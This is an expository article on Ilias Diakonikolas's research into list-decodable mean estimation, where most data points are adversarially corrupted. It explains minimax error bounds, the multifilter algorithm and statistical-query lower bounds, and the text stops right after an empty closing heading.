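# Ilias Diakonikolas on list-decodable learning when most data is corrupted

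## The problem: learning when fewer than half of the data points are genuine

List-decodable mean estimation, a problem in statistics and theoretical computer science, is the task of estimating the mean of a distribution when most of the data points come from somewhere else. Those other points may be chosen by an adversary, and the genuine points are not labeled. No method can reliably produce a single correct answer under these conditions, so an algorithm instead returns a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the true mean.

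Ilias Diakonikolas, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, designs algorithms for robust statistics, the study of estimators that still work when some of the data is bad. In 2016 he and five co-authors showed how to estimate a high-dimensional mean efficiently when a small fraction of the data is corrupted (published in journal form as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), *Robust Estimators in High-Dimensions Without the Computational Intractability*). His work on list-decodable estimation addresses the case where most of the data is corrupted.

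The 2016 paper addressed a difficulty that arises only in high dimensions. Suppose a fraction η of the points is bad and the rest come from a Gaussian in n dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error of about η per coordinate, and these errors can add up to about η√n overall. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, keeps the error at about η in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for large n. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, credit the 2016 paper with the first polynomial-time estimators whose error depends on the corrupted fraction but not on the dimension. These results all assume that η is below one half.

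### The setting

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) define the problem as follows in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*. The algorithm receives a set T of points in n-dimensional space and a number α below one half. A fraction α of the points, the inliers, are independent samples from a Gaussian with unknown mean µ and variance 1 in every direction. The other points, the outliers, can be arbitrary. An adversary with unlimited computing power may examine the inliers before placing the outliers where they do the most harm.

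This adversary adds points but does not delete any. The adversary in the 2016 work was slightly stronger. It saw a full set of genuine samples and chose which ones to replace, so it could also bias the sample by removing points. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) wrote the first paper on high-dimensional estimation with a corrupted majority, *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They note there that their error bounds grow by a factor of at most 1/√α against the stronger adversary.

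### Why one answer is not enough

The University of Washington lecture notes *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025) give perhaps the simplest example, with α equal to one half. Half of the points come from a Gaussian centred at µ, and half from an otherwise identical Gaussian centred at −µ. The dataset is a valid half-corrupted sample from either Gaussian. The two centres are 2‖µ‖ apart, where ‖µ‖ is the length of µ, so any single estimate is at least ‖µ‖ away from one of them. Moving the clusters further apart makes this error arbitrarily large. Collecting more data doesn't help, because even a perfect description of both clusters doesn't show which one is genuine.

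The problem is not specific to Gaussians. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of the textbook that Diakonikolas and Kane published in 2023, proves that no algorithm can reliably tell any two distributions apart when half or more of the data is corrupted. Suppose the genuine distribution is either X or Y. An adversary who controls half of the data can add samples from Y if X is genuine, or from X if Y is genuine. The algorithm sees an even mixture of X and Y in both cases.

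The ambiguity grows as α shrinks. If α is one tenth and the data form ten Gaussian clusters of equal size, all far apart, any of the ten could be the genuine data. The list therefore needs an entry for each cluster, and in general about 1/α entries. The adversary cannot force a much longer list by making more clusters of this kind, since each would then hold less than an α-fraction of the points and the algorithm could rule it out by counting. Diakonikolas and his co-authors accordingly give the best possible list size as 1/α, up to a constant factor.

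That is the minimum number of candidates, though, and an algorithm can return more. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) examines how a longer list can improve accuracy, and describes a polynomial-time algorithm that reduces the error to 0.01 when α is a small constant.

### The list as a relaxed goal

Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Santosh Vempala introduced the underlying model in 2008, in work on clustering. Charikar and colleagues applied it to high-dimensional estimation and called it list-decodable learning, by analogy with coding theory, where a decoder may return a few candidate messages when there are too many errors to recover a single one. In their definition, an efficient algorithm solves a problem in the list-decodable sense if it outputs at most m answers and at least one is accurate to within a stated error. For mean estimation, the error is the Euclidean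 distance from the true mean µ to the nearest candidate. The algorithm does not have to identify that candidate, which would take outside information, such as a few points known to be genuine.

The hard part is keeping the list's length near 1/α while also keeping the error independent of the dimension n. A list of a few times 1/α points picked at random from the dataset very likely contains an inlier, but a typical inlier lies about √n standard deviations from the inliers' true mean, which is 100 when n is 10,000. Averaging k inliers cuts this distance to √(n/k), but all k points have to be genuine, and Charikar and colleagues point out that one needs around (1/α)^k random groups of k points before one group is likely to be clean. Reducing the distance to one standard deviation this way requires k to equal n, which makes the list's length exponential in the dimension.

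Diakonikolas and Kane note another difference from the classical setting, where the corrupted fraction is small and the unavoidable error shrinks to zero as that fraction does. In the list-decodable setting, the unavoidable error often grows without limit as α falls towards zero, even though the list grows too. How fast the error grows depends on how tightly the genuine data concentrates around its mean.

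Diakonikolas and colleagues justify studying this hostile setting with a practical reason, a theoretical reason and a link to another problem. They give the practical reason in one sentence, saying the setting is well motivated by "pressing machine learning applications" and citing earlier papers. In one of those papers, Charikar and colleagues are more concrete. They mention crowdsourced datasets and unreliable sensors, and observe that a fixed budget often buys either a small careful dataset or a large sloppy one, so it is useful to know what the sloppy one is good for. The theoretical reason is that the setting is fundamental and little was known about it.

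The link to learning mixtures of Gaussians matters more in the paper by Diakonikolas and his co-authors, since half of their results depend on it. A mixture of Gaussians is a dataset in which each point comes from one of several Gaussian clusters. If we treat any one cluster as the genuine data, the points in the other clusters are outliers, so an algorithm that copes with arbitrary outliers can find that cluster without knowing anything about the rest.

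Their 2019 survey mostly covers the case where a minority of the data is corrupted, and treats list-decodable learning near the end as a related setting. In the 2023 textbook, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the topic has its own 47-page chapter, *List-Decodable Learning*, the fifth of eight. The book's opening chapter presents it as the exception to the rule that the corrupted fraction must stay below one half.

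### The first efficient algorithm

Charikar and colleagues studied a general setting in which each data point i comes with a convex loss function f_i(w), which measures how badly a parameter w fits that point. The goal is to find a w whose average loss over the genuine distribution is close to the minimum. Mean estimation is the case where f_i(w) is the squared distance from w to the point x_i. Linear and logistic regression are also special cases, with different losses.

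Their optimism comes from the intuition that outliers can shift the answer by a lot only if they look different from the inliers, which gives an algorithm a chance of separating them out.

To turn this into an algorithm, they first change the fitting problem. Ordinary fitting looks for one w that minimises the total loss, and then a single outlier with an extreme loss function can drag w anywhere. So they give every point its own parameter w_i and require only that all the w_i lie inside a common ellipse centred at the origin. The quantity to minimise is

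Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ · trace(Y),

where the matrix Y describes the ellipse, its trace is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, λ sets the price of a large ellipse, and c_i is a weight on point i that starts at 1. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. An outlier no longer has any direct hold on the parameters of the inliers. It can affect them only by stretching the ellipse.

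An outlier can still stretch the ellipse a great deal if its loss is steep enough. To find such points, the algorithm compares each point i's fitted parameter w_i with the best-fitting average of the parameters of at least α|T|/2 points, where |T| is the number of points in the dataset. Because a fraction α of the dataset comes from the same distribution as an inlier, this average usually fits an inlier almost as well as its own w_i. If w_i is far from the other points' parameters, the point's loss is much higher under the average, and the algorithm lowers the point's weight c_i in proportion to the increase. It then solves the program again with the new weights, and stops once the ellipse is small enough.

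Reweighting the points also takes weight from some inliers. But in each round, the inliers lose at most half as large a fraction of their original weight as the whole dataset does. The dataset cannot lose more than all of its weight, so the inliers keep at least half of theirs throughout.

The accuracy of the final answer depends on a quantity S, which measures how strongly the inliers' gradients (the directions in which each point would push w) vary along any single direction. For mean estimation, S is about σ, the standard deviation of the inliers in the direction where they vary most. The method avoids the factor √n because, although a typical inlier is far from the mean, its deviation spreads over n directions, and along any one of them the inliers vary by only about σ. Bounded covariance alone, meaning a variance of at most σ² in every direction, doesn't rule out a few extreme inliers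 that would inflate S. The authors therefore prove that, given at least n inliers, at least half of them very likely form a well-behaved subset, and they treat that subset as the good data.

One run of this procedure is not enough to estimate means well. If r is the radius of the region that might contain µ, the run yields a small ellipse containing a point whose squared distance from µ is of order σr/√α, which is a poor bound when r is large. But the individual parameters of the inliers are now much closer together than before, so the algorithm clusters the w_i and runs again on each cluster with a smaller r. The clustering uses padded decompositions, a technique for partitioning space that can find a cluster no matter how the remaining points are arranged.

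If we ignore constants and logarithms, each round replaces the radius r with the square root of σr/√α. With α at 0.01 and a starting radius of 1,000σ, the radius drops to 100σ, then to about 32σ, then to about 18σ. It keeps shrinking towards σ/√α, which is 10σ in this example.

The theorem for means assumes that the inliers have variance at most σ² in every direction and that the dataset has at least n/α points. With high probability, the algorithm then outputs a list of order 1/α candidates, one of which lies within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. This bound is σ/√α up to a logarithmic factor. The dimension affects how many points the algorithm needs but not the error. When α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough. The same approach can cluster mixtures whose components are far enough apart.

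### What was still unknown

Charikar and colleagues did not know whether their error bound of about √(1/α) was optimal. They proved that no method does better than about √(log(1/α)), even for Gaussian inliers, and wrote that the best achievable error could be at either bound or somewhere in between. With one inlier in a thousand, √(1/α) is about 32 standard deviations and √(log(1/α)) is under 3. They also had reason to suspect that closing this gap would be hard, at least for efficient algorithms, because any better dependence on α would have improved on the best known efficient methods for the long-studied problem of clustering well-separated data.

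Diakonikolas and colleagues were surprised by how little anyone understood about the problem, including the smallest error that a list of reasonable length could achieve with unlimited computing time. They asked whether 1/√α was the best possible error, and whether extra structure in the genuine data would permit a smaller one. The existing algorithm could not settle the second question, because it uses only the first two moments of the data (in effect the means and covariances) and so does no better when the genuine data is exactly Gaussian than when it merely has bounded covariance. A Gaussian has far more structure, since its mean and covariance determine all of its higher moments.

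## The smallest error any method can guarantee

An error of order 1/√α is the best possible if we know only that the inliers have bounded covariance, but a much smaller error is possible if they are Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this by working out the minimax error, which is the smallest error any method can guarantee against the worst adversary, even with unlimited data and running time.

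Their theorem covers lists of about 1/α candidates, and its bounds are accurate up to constant factors. For Gaussian inliers with variance 1 in every direction, the minimax error is √log(1/α). The same bound applies to subgaussian inliers, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. For heavier tails, the error depends on how many central moments are bounded. The kth central moment in a direction is the average kth power of a point's deviation from the mean along that direction. If the first k moments are bounded, for some even k, the minimax error is α^(−1/k). Bounded covariance is the case k = 2, which gives 1/√α.

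When one data point in 10,000 is an inlier, the smallest error any method can guarantee, ignoring constants, is 100 standard deviations if the inliers have bounded covariance, 10 if their fourth moments are bounded too, and about 3 if they are Gaussian.

Each of the two values that Charikar and colleagues had left open is correct under a different assumption. Their algorithm was already within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error for inliers with bounded covariance, and a much smaller error requires stronger assumptions about the inliers.

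### Why a short list is enough

A counting argument proves that these errors are achievable. It uses a distance u large enough that, in any direction, at most a fraction α/20 of the genuine distribution lies more than u from its mean. Given enough samples, at most a fraction α/10 of the inliers lie more than u from that mean in any direction.

Call a location x plausible if the dataset contains a group of at least α|T| points such that, along every direction, all but a fraction α/10 of the group lies within u of x. The true mean is plausible because the inliers are such a group. The list starts with any plausible location and adds others, each at least 2u from all those already picked, until no more can be added. The true mean is then within 2u of a candidate on the list.

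The remaining step is to show that the list is short. We can project all the data onto the line through any two candidates at least 2u apart. No point on that line is closer than u to both candidates, so any data point in both candidates' groups must be one of the few exceptions in at least one group. The two groups therefore barely overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 points and α is 0.1. Each candidate needs a group of 100 points, at most 1% of which (one point) can be an exception in any given direction, so two groups share at most 2 points. The proof uses a list of 5/α candidates, which is 50 here. The sizes of their groups would add up to 5,000. The 1,225 pairs of groups share at most 2,450 points in total, so the groups would cover at least 5,000 − 2,450 = 2,550 different points. The dataset has only 1,000, so the list can't have 50 candidates. The same count rules out even 12 candidates,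 which would need at least 1,200 − 132 = 1,068 points.

Only u differs between families of distributions. Gaussian tails shrink like exp(−u²/2), so u only has to be of order √log(1/α). With bounded covariance, Chebyshev's inequality gives u of order 1/√α, and the analogous inequality for kth moments gives α^(−1/k). The dimension affects only the number of samples, which has to be of order n/α³. Searching for all the possible groups takes exponential time, so the algorithm is not practical.

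### One dataset, many possible means

To prove that no method can do better, it is enough to find a single dataset that many distant means explain equally well.

The construction for bounded covariance uses points with n independent coordinates. Let α be 0.02, and let each coordinate be +5 with probability 2%, −5 with probability 2%, and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of 1. The points whose 17th coordinate is +5 make up 2% of the data. Their mean is 5 in that coordinate and 0 in all the others, and their variance is at most 1 in every direction, so they could be the inliers. The same is true of every other coordinate, so there are n possible means. Any two of them are about 7 apart, which is 1/√α, so a candidate can be within 3.5 of at most one. A list with fewer than n/2 candidates therefore misses more than half of the possible means, and a list whose length depends only on α is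 too short once n is large enough.

This trick doesn't work for Gaussian inliers, because the points selected by such a rule are not Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead place many Gaussians around the origin, centred in random directions at a distance of order √log(1/α). Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the centres are far apart. They make the density of the data at each location proportional to the largest of the Gaussian densities there. If this maximum integrates to at most 1/α over the whole space, every Gaussian accounts for at least an α-fraction of the data, and any of them could be the inlier distribution.

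The total mass hardly grows with the number of Gaussians, because each Gaussian's density is at most 1/(2α) times that of a standard Gaussian centred at the origin, except far out in its own direction. Even together, these exceptional regions add almost no mass. For any fixed power p, there is room for (1/α)^p centres at distances of order √(log(1/α)/p) from one another. Therefore, no list of length polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error smaller than √log(1/α) by more than a constant factor. This bound holds even when the covariance is known, whereas the earlier lower bound of the same order assumed it was unknown.

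The construction for k bounded moments again uses a shift hidden in one of n coordinates. It shows that the error can still be of order α^(−1/k) even if the first k central moments of the inliers exactly match a Gaussian's.

### What a longer list buys

The power p in the Gaussian construction suggests how error and list length trade off. If we set √(log(1/α)/p) equal to a target error ε, then p is log(1/α)/ε², and (1/α)^p becomes exp(log²(1/α)/ε²). In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Kane, Ziyun Chen, Spencer Compton and Jerry Li proved that, up to a constant in the exponent, a list of this length is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for error ε. This length does not depend on the dimension, and it was not previously known whether any list of dimension-independent length could achieve a small error.

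Halving the error raises the length of the list to the fourth power. When a quarter of the points are genuine and the dimension is high enough, the constants in the lower-bound proof imply that the adversary can force a list of about 200 candidates for an error of 0.1, and of more than 10^260 for an error of 0.01.

Earlier proofs could not guarantee small errors because of how they identified the mean. Roughly, they found a group of points that shared at least α²|T| points with the inliers, and showed that this overlap, together with some regularity of the group, kept the group's mean close to the true one. This kind of argument can't be used to distinguish the true distribution from the same distribution restricted to an event of probability α, and the two can have quite different means. The top 1% of a standard Gaussian, for example, has a mean of about 2.7 rather than 0.

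The new proof compares regions of space instead of groups of points. Each candidate mean has a cell, the set of locations closer to it than to any other candidate. Let q_i be the share of the Gaussian centred at candidate i that falls in its own cell. If candidate i is a possible explanation of the data, its cell must contain at least a fraction αq_i of all the data. The cells don't overlap, so the q_i sum to at most 1/α. When the candidates are far apart, each q_i is at least one half, so the list has at most 2/α entries. But each q_i may be tiny when the candidates are close together, so the proof has to show that the sum still grows with the number of candidates.

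To do so, the proof compares q_i with p_i, the probability that a random standard Gaussian vector has a larger inner product with candidate i than with any other candidate. The p_i add up to 1. If we shift cell i so that its candidate is at the origin, the cell contains the region that defines p_i and every point within ε/2 of that region. When p_i is small, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that thickening the region in this way multiplies its probability by at least about exp(cε√log(1/p_i)), for some constant c.

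Suppose there are L candidates and every p_i equals 1/L. The q_i then add up to at least exp(cε√log L). Since the sum cannot exceed 1/α, log L is at most of order log²(1/α)/ε², the stated bound. In general the p_i need not be equal, but Sudakov's inequality, a result about the maximum of Gaussian variables, prevents them from being concentrated on too few candidates.

The polynomial-time algorithm in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* produces a list of this length. It starts from a rough list with error of order √log(1/α), finds a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the true mean, and searches a fine grid inside that subspace. Its running time is at most

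n^(C·log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/ε²))),

where C is a constant and Õ hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in n only for fixed α and ε. With α at 0.25 and ε at 0.01, the exponent of n is about 19,000 times C, and the second term is doubly exponential in a number of similar size. The result is important because it shows that the obstacle to high accuracy is not the dimension. Nobody could run the algorithm at these settings.

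### Choosing from the list with trusted points

A list is of limited use to someone who needs one answer. Charikar and colleagues proposed semi-verified learning as a way to get a single answer. The algorithm receives the usual untrusted dataset plus a small number of verified points, known to come from the genuine distribution. They modelled the idea on semi-supervised learning, where a few labelled examples supplement a large unlabelled dataset.

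An algorithm for either problem can be turned into one for the other. Given a list of m candidates, about log m verified points are enough to choose between them, because the chance of error in each comparison falls exponentially with the number of verified points. Each comparison projects the verified points onto the line through two candidates and picks the candidate nearer to the average of the projected points. Conversely, a method that needs t verified points can be run on random groups of t untrusted points, and its answers form the list. About (1/α)^t groups are enough for one to be clean. If α is 0.1 and t is 3, the list has about 1,000 candidates.

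For some problems other than mean estimation, a single verified point can be enough. This works when the loss depends on a data point only through its inner product with the unknown parameter, because the untrusted data has already confined the parameter to a small ellipse.

For mean estimation, the final answer can only be about as good as the best candidate, so a more accurate list gives a more accurate answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* shows that about log L/ε² trusted points are enough to reach error ε, where L is the length of the list. This is of order log²(1/α)/ε⁴ and does not depend on the dimension n, whereas using trusted points alone would take about n/ε² of them. In a million dimensions, with α at 0.25 and ε at 0.1, and again ignoring constants, that is 19,000 trusted points instead of 100 million. However, the untrusted dataset has to contain at least n^(O(log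 L)) + exp(L) points, so the saving in trusted data is only theoretical at these values.

### An adversary who can only hide data

Another way to get a single answer is to assume a weaker adversary. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) study an adversary who can make genuine samples go missing but cannot add fake ones. For each location, the adversary chooses the probability that a sample there survives, which must be at least α. Other researchers proposed this model in 2024 to describe data that goes missing for systematic reasons. For example, people with depression are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires.

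The parameter α plays much the same role as before, since the data behaves like a mixture in which an α-fraction is a clean sample and the rest is a biased selection. But now, with enough samples, a method can recover the mean to any accuracy, even when α is below one half.

The reason is that the ratio between the densities of two Gaussians with different means grows without limit in the tails. If the means are ε apart on a line, the densities at a distance x from the midpoint differ by a factor of exp(εx). The adversary can change the density at any location by a factor of at most 1/α by hiding samples, so it cannot make the two Gaussians look the same beyond a distance of log(1/α)/ε. If it can hide up to 90% of the samples at any location and the means are one standard deviation apart, this distance is 2.3, and about one sample in a hundred lies beyond it on a given side. If the means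 are half a standard deviation apart, the distance is 4.6, and about one sample in 500,000 lies beyond it.

Because such samples are rare, high accuracy requires many samples overall. The number needed is about n/(αε²) plus a term of the form exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)). This second term has the same form as the list length needed for error ε against the stronger adversary.

The known method that came close to this sample count had to check exponentially many directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a faster algorithm that starts from a rough estimate of the mean. They knew of no efficient way to get one directly when most of the samples may be affected, so they run a list-decodable estimator. It returns about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is within order √log(1/α) of the true mean.

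A tournament then picks one candidate. For each pair, the algorithm projects the visible samples onto the line through the two candidates, estimates the mean along that line (the median will do) and eliminates the candidate farther from the estimate. This works because the adversary can only hide points. At least an α-fraction of the original samples remain visible on average, and half of the visible ones lie on each side of their median, so the median cannot be in the outermost α/2 of the true distribution on either side. With α at 0.1, it is at most about 1.6 standard deviations from the true mean. An adversary who could add points could put the median anywhere, and the method would fail. The winner's error is at most about twice that of the best candidate, plus a small term.

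After recentring the data on the winner, the algorithm computes moments of the visible samples up to an order of about (log(1/α)/ε)². If the true mean is still more than about ε away along some direction, one of these moments must differ noticeably from a Gaussian's. The algorithm collects the directions with large moments into a subspace whose dimension depends only on α and ε, and runs the slow, exhaustive method inside it. It needs roughly as many samples as n raised to the order of the highest moment, far more than the minimum. The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't do much better. Any statistical query algorithm, which accesses the data only through approximate averages, needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that corresponds to nearly as many samples.

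## How the algorithm removes outliers, and what limits its speed

The exhaustive search that achieves the minimax error takes exponential time. Diakonikolas and colleagues come close to that error much faster by removing outliers a few at a time. Their method builds on the filter from the 2016 work on data with only a small corrupted fraction.

That filter measures the variance of the data in every direction, which would be about 1 for clean Gaussian data. If no direction has a variance much larger than 1, the average of the dataset is close to the true mean, and the filter returns that average. Otherwise it projects the points onto the direction of largest variance, discards those unexpectedly far from the median, and starts again.

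When most points are outliers, the median can be far from the inliers. If α is 0.1 and the data form ten distant clusters along a line, the median falls in the middle. A filter that keeps only the points near the median will remove the inliers if they form an outer cluster.

The variance can also look normal when the data is corrupted. Suppose 1% of the points are inliers, centred 10 standard deviations away from the outliers, and the adversary gives the outliers no spread in that direction. The distance between the two groups adds 0.99 to the variance and the inliers' own spread adds 0.01, so the total is 1. The filter therefore removes nothing and returns the average of the dataset, which is 9.9 standard deviations from the true mean. In general, an α-fraction of points displaced by 1/√α adds only about 1 to the variance, so checking variances alone can't bring the error below order 1/√α.

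### Why higher-degree polynomials help

The fourth moment easily reveals the same cluster because higher powers give distant points more weight. For a standard Gaussian, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean along a line is 3. In the example, the inliers alone contribute about 0.01 × 10⁴, or 100. In general, an α-fraction of points displaced by 1/√α adds about 1/α. A cluster at distance r adds about αr^(2d) to the moment of order 2d, so it can go undetected only if r is at most about α^(−1/(2d)).

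In n dimensions, it is hard to know which directions to check for outliers. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, cite a proof that even closely approximating the largest fourth moment over all directions is NP-hard. Diakonikolas and his co-authors instead search a larger family, all polynomials of degree d in the n coordinates. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, which computers solve quickly.

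### From one dataset to a list of candidates

The algorithm starts with a rough clustering. Nearly all inliers lie within a distance of order √n of their mean, so it looks for non-overlapping balls of about that radius that each contain at least an α-fraction of the points. There can be at most 1/α such balls. It then triples the radius of each ball, so that at least one contains nearly all the inliers, and treats the points in each ball as a separate dataset. This removes points so far away that a few of them could dominate a high moment.

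Within each ball, the algorithm subtracts the sample mean from every point and evaluates about n^d Hermite polynomials of degree d. When suitably scaled, these polynomials have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another on standard Gaussian data. In one dimension, for example, the scaled polynomial of degree 2 is (x² − 1)/√2. The algorithm averages the product of each pair of polynomials over the dataset and puts the averages in a matrix. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the largest mean square that any normalised combination of the polynomials reaches on the data, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the coefficients of that combination.

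If the eigenvalue is small, the algorithm outputs the sample mean. If the true mean is a distance r from the sample mean, the Hermite polynomial in that direction takes values of about r^d at typical inliers, which adds about αr^(2d) to the polynomial's mean square. A small eigenvalue therefore means that r is at most α^(−1/(2d)), up to factors that depend on d and log(1/α).

If the eigenvalue is large, the algorithm has found a polynomial p that behaves differently on the data than it should. The algorithm then sorts the points by their value of p. We assume for now that p has variance at most 1 on the inlier distribution. Nearly all the inliers' values then lie within a distance R of their average, where R is of order log(1/α)^(d/2). That average is unknown.

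Sometimes a single short interval contains all but an α/2-fraction of the values. The inliers are at least an α-fraction of the points, so their average must lie in or near the interval, and points far outside are mostly outliers. The algorithm finds a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian tail would allow, and removes them. The fraction of inliers removed is at most α/8 times the fraction of the whole dataset removed. If α is 0.1, discarding 8% of the dataset removes at most 0.1% of the inliers.

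If no short interval works, several groups of points could be the inliers. The algorithm then chooses a threshold t and forms two subsets, one containing the points where p exceeds t − R and the other those where p is below t + R. The overlap ensures that one subset keeps nearly all the inliers, whichever side of t their average is on. This step, the multifilter, replaces the median of the older method.

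Suppose a dataset of 1,000 points with α = 0.1 splits into subsets of 600 and 550, with 150 points in both. The 100 inliers make up about 0.167 of the larger subset if they are all in it, or about 0.182 of the smaller one if they are all there. The algorithm can't tell from the data which is the case, so it assigns each subset its own possible inlier fraction and continues with both.

Repeated splitting could create an enormous number of subsets, so the algorithm accepts a threshold only if the sum of 1/α² over the two subsets is no larger than 1/α² was before the split. Here the sum falls from 100 to 36 + 30.25, or about 66. The algorithm would reject a split into 900 and 800 points, which would raise the sum to 145. No inlier fraction can exceed 1, so every subset contributes at least 1 to the sum, and the original 1,000 points can never be split into more than 100 subsets at a time.

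A suitable threshold always exists when the algorithm needs one. If every threshold failed, the fraction of points further out would roughly square with each step of 2R away from the median. After about log log(1/α) steps, almost no points would remain, so a short interval would contain nearly all the values and the algorithm would have trimmed instead.

The algorithm repeats the procedure on each subset until it either outputs a sample mean or discards the subset because the required inlier fraction has risen above 1. Across all the initial balls, this gives at most order 1/α³ candidates. A last step uses the same kind of counting as the minimax proof to shorten the list to order 1/α, and increases the error by at most a constant factor.

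### A variance that depends on the unknown mean

The multifilter needs p to have a small variance on the inliers. A linear polynomial always does, because its variance doesn't depend on the mean. At higher degrees the variance does depend on the mean, which the algorithm is trying to find. If x comes from a Gaussian with mean µ and variance 1, then x² has variance 2 + 4µ², which is 2 when µ is 0 and 402 when µ is 10. A large spread in x² could therefore come from outliers, or from inliers centred far from the sample mean. In the second case the inliers' values extend well beyond R, and the multifilter could split them.

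Diakonikolas and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using higher moments. They overcome it by reducing the question to linear functions. They prove that the mean square of p over the inliers is a weighted sum of squares of simpler polynomials, evaluated at the true mean µ. For x² − 1, it is 2 + 4µ² + µ⁴, the sum of the squares of √2, 2µ and µ². The algorithm has to check that all of these simpler polynomials are small at µ, even though µ is unknown.

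The algorithm does this by giving each factor its own variable. If x₁ and x₂ are independent inliers, the average of x₁x₂ is µ². The algorithm replaces the variables with random data points, one at a time. When µ² is large, the product tends to be large if both points are inliers, which happens with probability about α² (or α^d with d variables). The polynomial started at a moderate size, so in that case at least one substitution must have increased it sharply.

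In this example, replacing x₁ with a data point t leaves the linear function t·x₂, whose size is |t|. A jump means |t| is unusually large for a noticeable share of the data, so the linear function x has too much spread. Its variance on the inliers is 1 for any µ, so the multifilter can safely use it. With more variables and dimensions, the squared size after each substitution is a quadratic function of the inserted point. The algorithm breaks this quadratic into squares of linear functions and tests each one.

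If any test fails, the algorithm uses that linear function to trim or split the dataset, or discards the dataset. If every test passes, the variance of p is bounded and the multifilter can use p itself. These tests take a lot of computation. The algorithm tries about 1/α random points at each of d stages, so the number of tests grows roughly as (1/α)^d.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 of the paper covers any degree d and any dataset in which at least a 2α-fraction of the points are inliers (the 2 affects only constants). With high probability, the algorithm returns a list of order 1/α candidates, at least one of which has an error of order

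α^(−1/(2d)) · √d · (d + log(1/α)) · log²(2 + log(1/α)).

For a fixed probability of failure, it needs about (d!)²n^(4d)/α⁷ points and runs in time (nd/α)^O(d).

When α is 10⁻⁶, the leading term α^(−1/(2d)) is 1,000 for d = 1, 31.6 for d = 2 and 5.6 for d = 4. The other factors in the bound multiply these by about 110, 170 and 270, giving roughly 113,000, 5,400 and 1,500. The bound is smallest at d = 8, where it is near 1,100, still without the unspecified constant. The minimax error for this α is below 4, again ignoring constants. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for understanding how the error grows as α shrinks, and much less useful for predicting accuracy on a particular dataset.

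For any fixed ε > 0, a large enough constant d gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order α^(−ε). The paper's abstract has α^ε, but the minus sign is needed because otherwise the error would shrink as inliers became rarer. If d grows in proportion to log(1/α), the leading term becomes a constant and the error is log^(3/2)(1/α), up to smaller logarithmic factors. The running time is then (n/α)^O(log(1/α)), which is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically.

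Diakonikolas and his co-authors suggest that the method may be practical for small d, because it uses eigenvalue computations instead of the convex program of Charikar and colleagues. The sample sizes in the theorem don't support this. In 100 dimensions, with α = 0.1 and d = 2, the formula gives 4 × 10²³ points, ignoring constant factors.

### Evidence against a much faster algorithm

The exponent in the running time grows with d, and the same paper gives evidence that this is hard to avoid. It constructs a mixture that contains a distant cluster but whose first d moments exactly match those of a standard Gaussian. A cluster of weight α at distance α^(−1/d) contributes α · (α^(−1/d))^d = 1 to the dth moment, and no more than that to the lower ones. These contributions are small enough to cancel by taking a standard Gaussian for the rest of the mixture and slightly reshaping its density between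 −1 and 1. (The distance has to include a constant that depends on d.) If the cluster were much further out, its contribution to the dth moment would be too large to cancel.

Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into a hard problem by placing the one-dimensional mixture along a secret direction in n dimensions and making the data standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Locating the inliers requires finding the secret direction among exponentially many candidates that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

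They prove that this defeats statistical query (SQ) algorithms, whose queries return only approximate averages of bounded functions of single points. An SQ algorithm that achieves error of order α^(−1/d) with a list of less than exponential length must either make 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries or use queries accurate to within

2^O((1/α)^(2/d)) · n^(−Ω(d)).

Estimating an average that precisely takes about n^Ω(d) samples, as long as n is large enough to outweigh the first factor. To keep the error to a power of log(1/α), d must grow as α shrinks. The authors therefore think it unlikely that an algorithm can achieve such an error in time polynomial in both n and 1/α.

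The theorem needs no unproven assumptions, but it applies only to algorithms that use the data through averages. It doesn't cover methods that compare individual points, and such methods have solved problems that similar reasoning predicted to be hard. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) examines a related test, which treats a problem as hard if no low-degree polynomial of the whole dataset can solve it. Gaussian elimination and some lattice algorithms were already known exceptions, although they fail when a little random noise is added.

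Their own counterexample tolerates noise. In a simple version, one distribution puts a fraction 1/√n of its points exactly at the origin, and another puts none there. With n = 10,000, about one point in a hundred from the first distribution would be at the origin. Polynomials of degree up to order √n/log n can't reliably distinguish the two distributions, but a program that checks for points at the origin can do so immediately. They conjecture, but do not prove, that efficient SQ algorithms also fail on a version of this problem.

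This shortcut doesn't work for the hidden Gaussian cluster, because its points spread out in all n dimensions and so don't coincide or line up. Jia and Vijayaraghavan also note that researchers believe problems with a single hidden non-Gaussian direction are computationally hard. The SQ bound is therefore good evidence of how hard this problem is, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of algorithms.

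### Later algorithms

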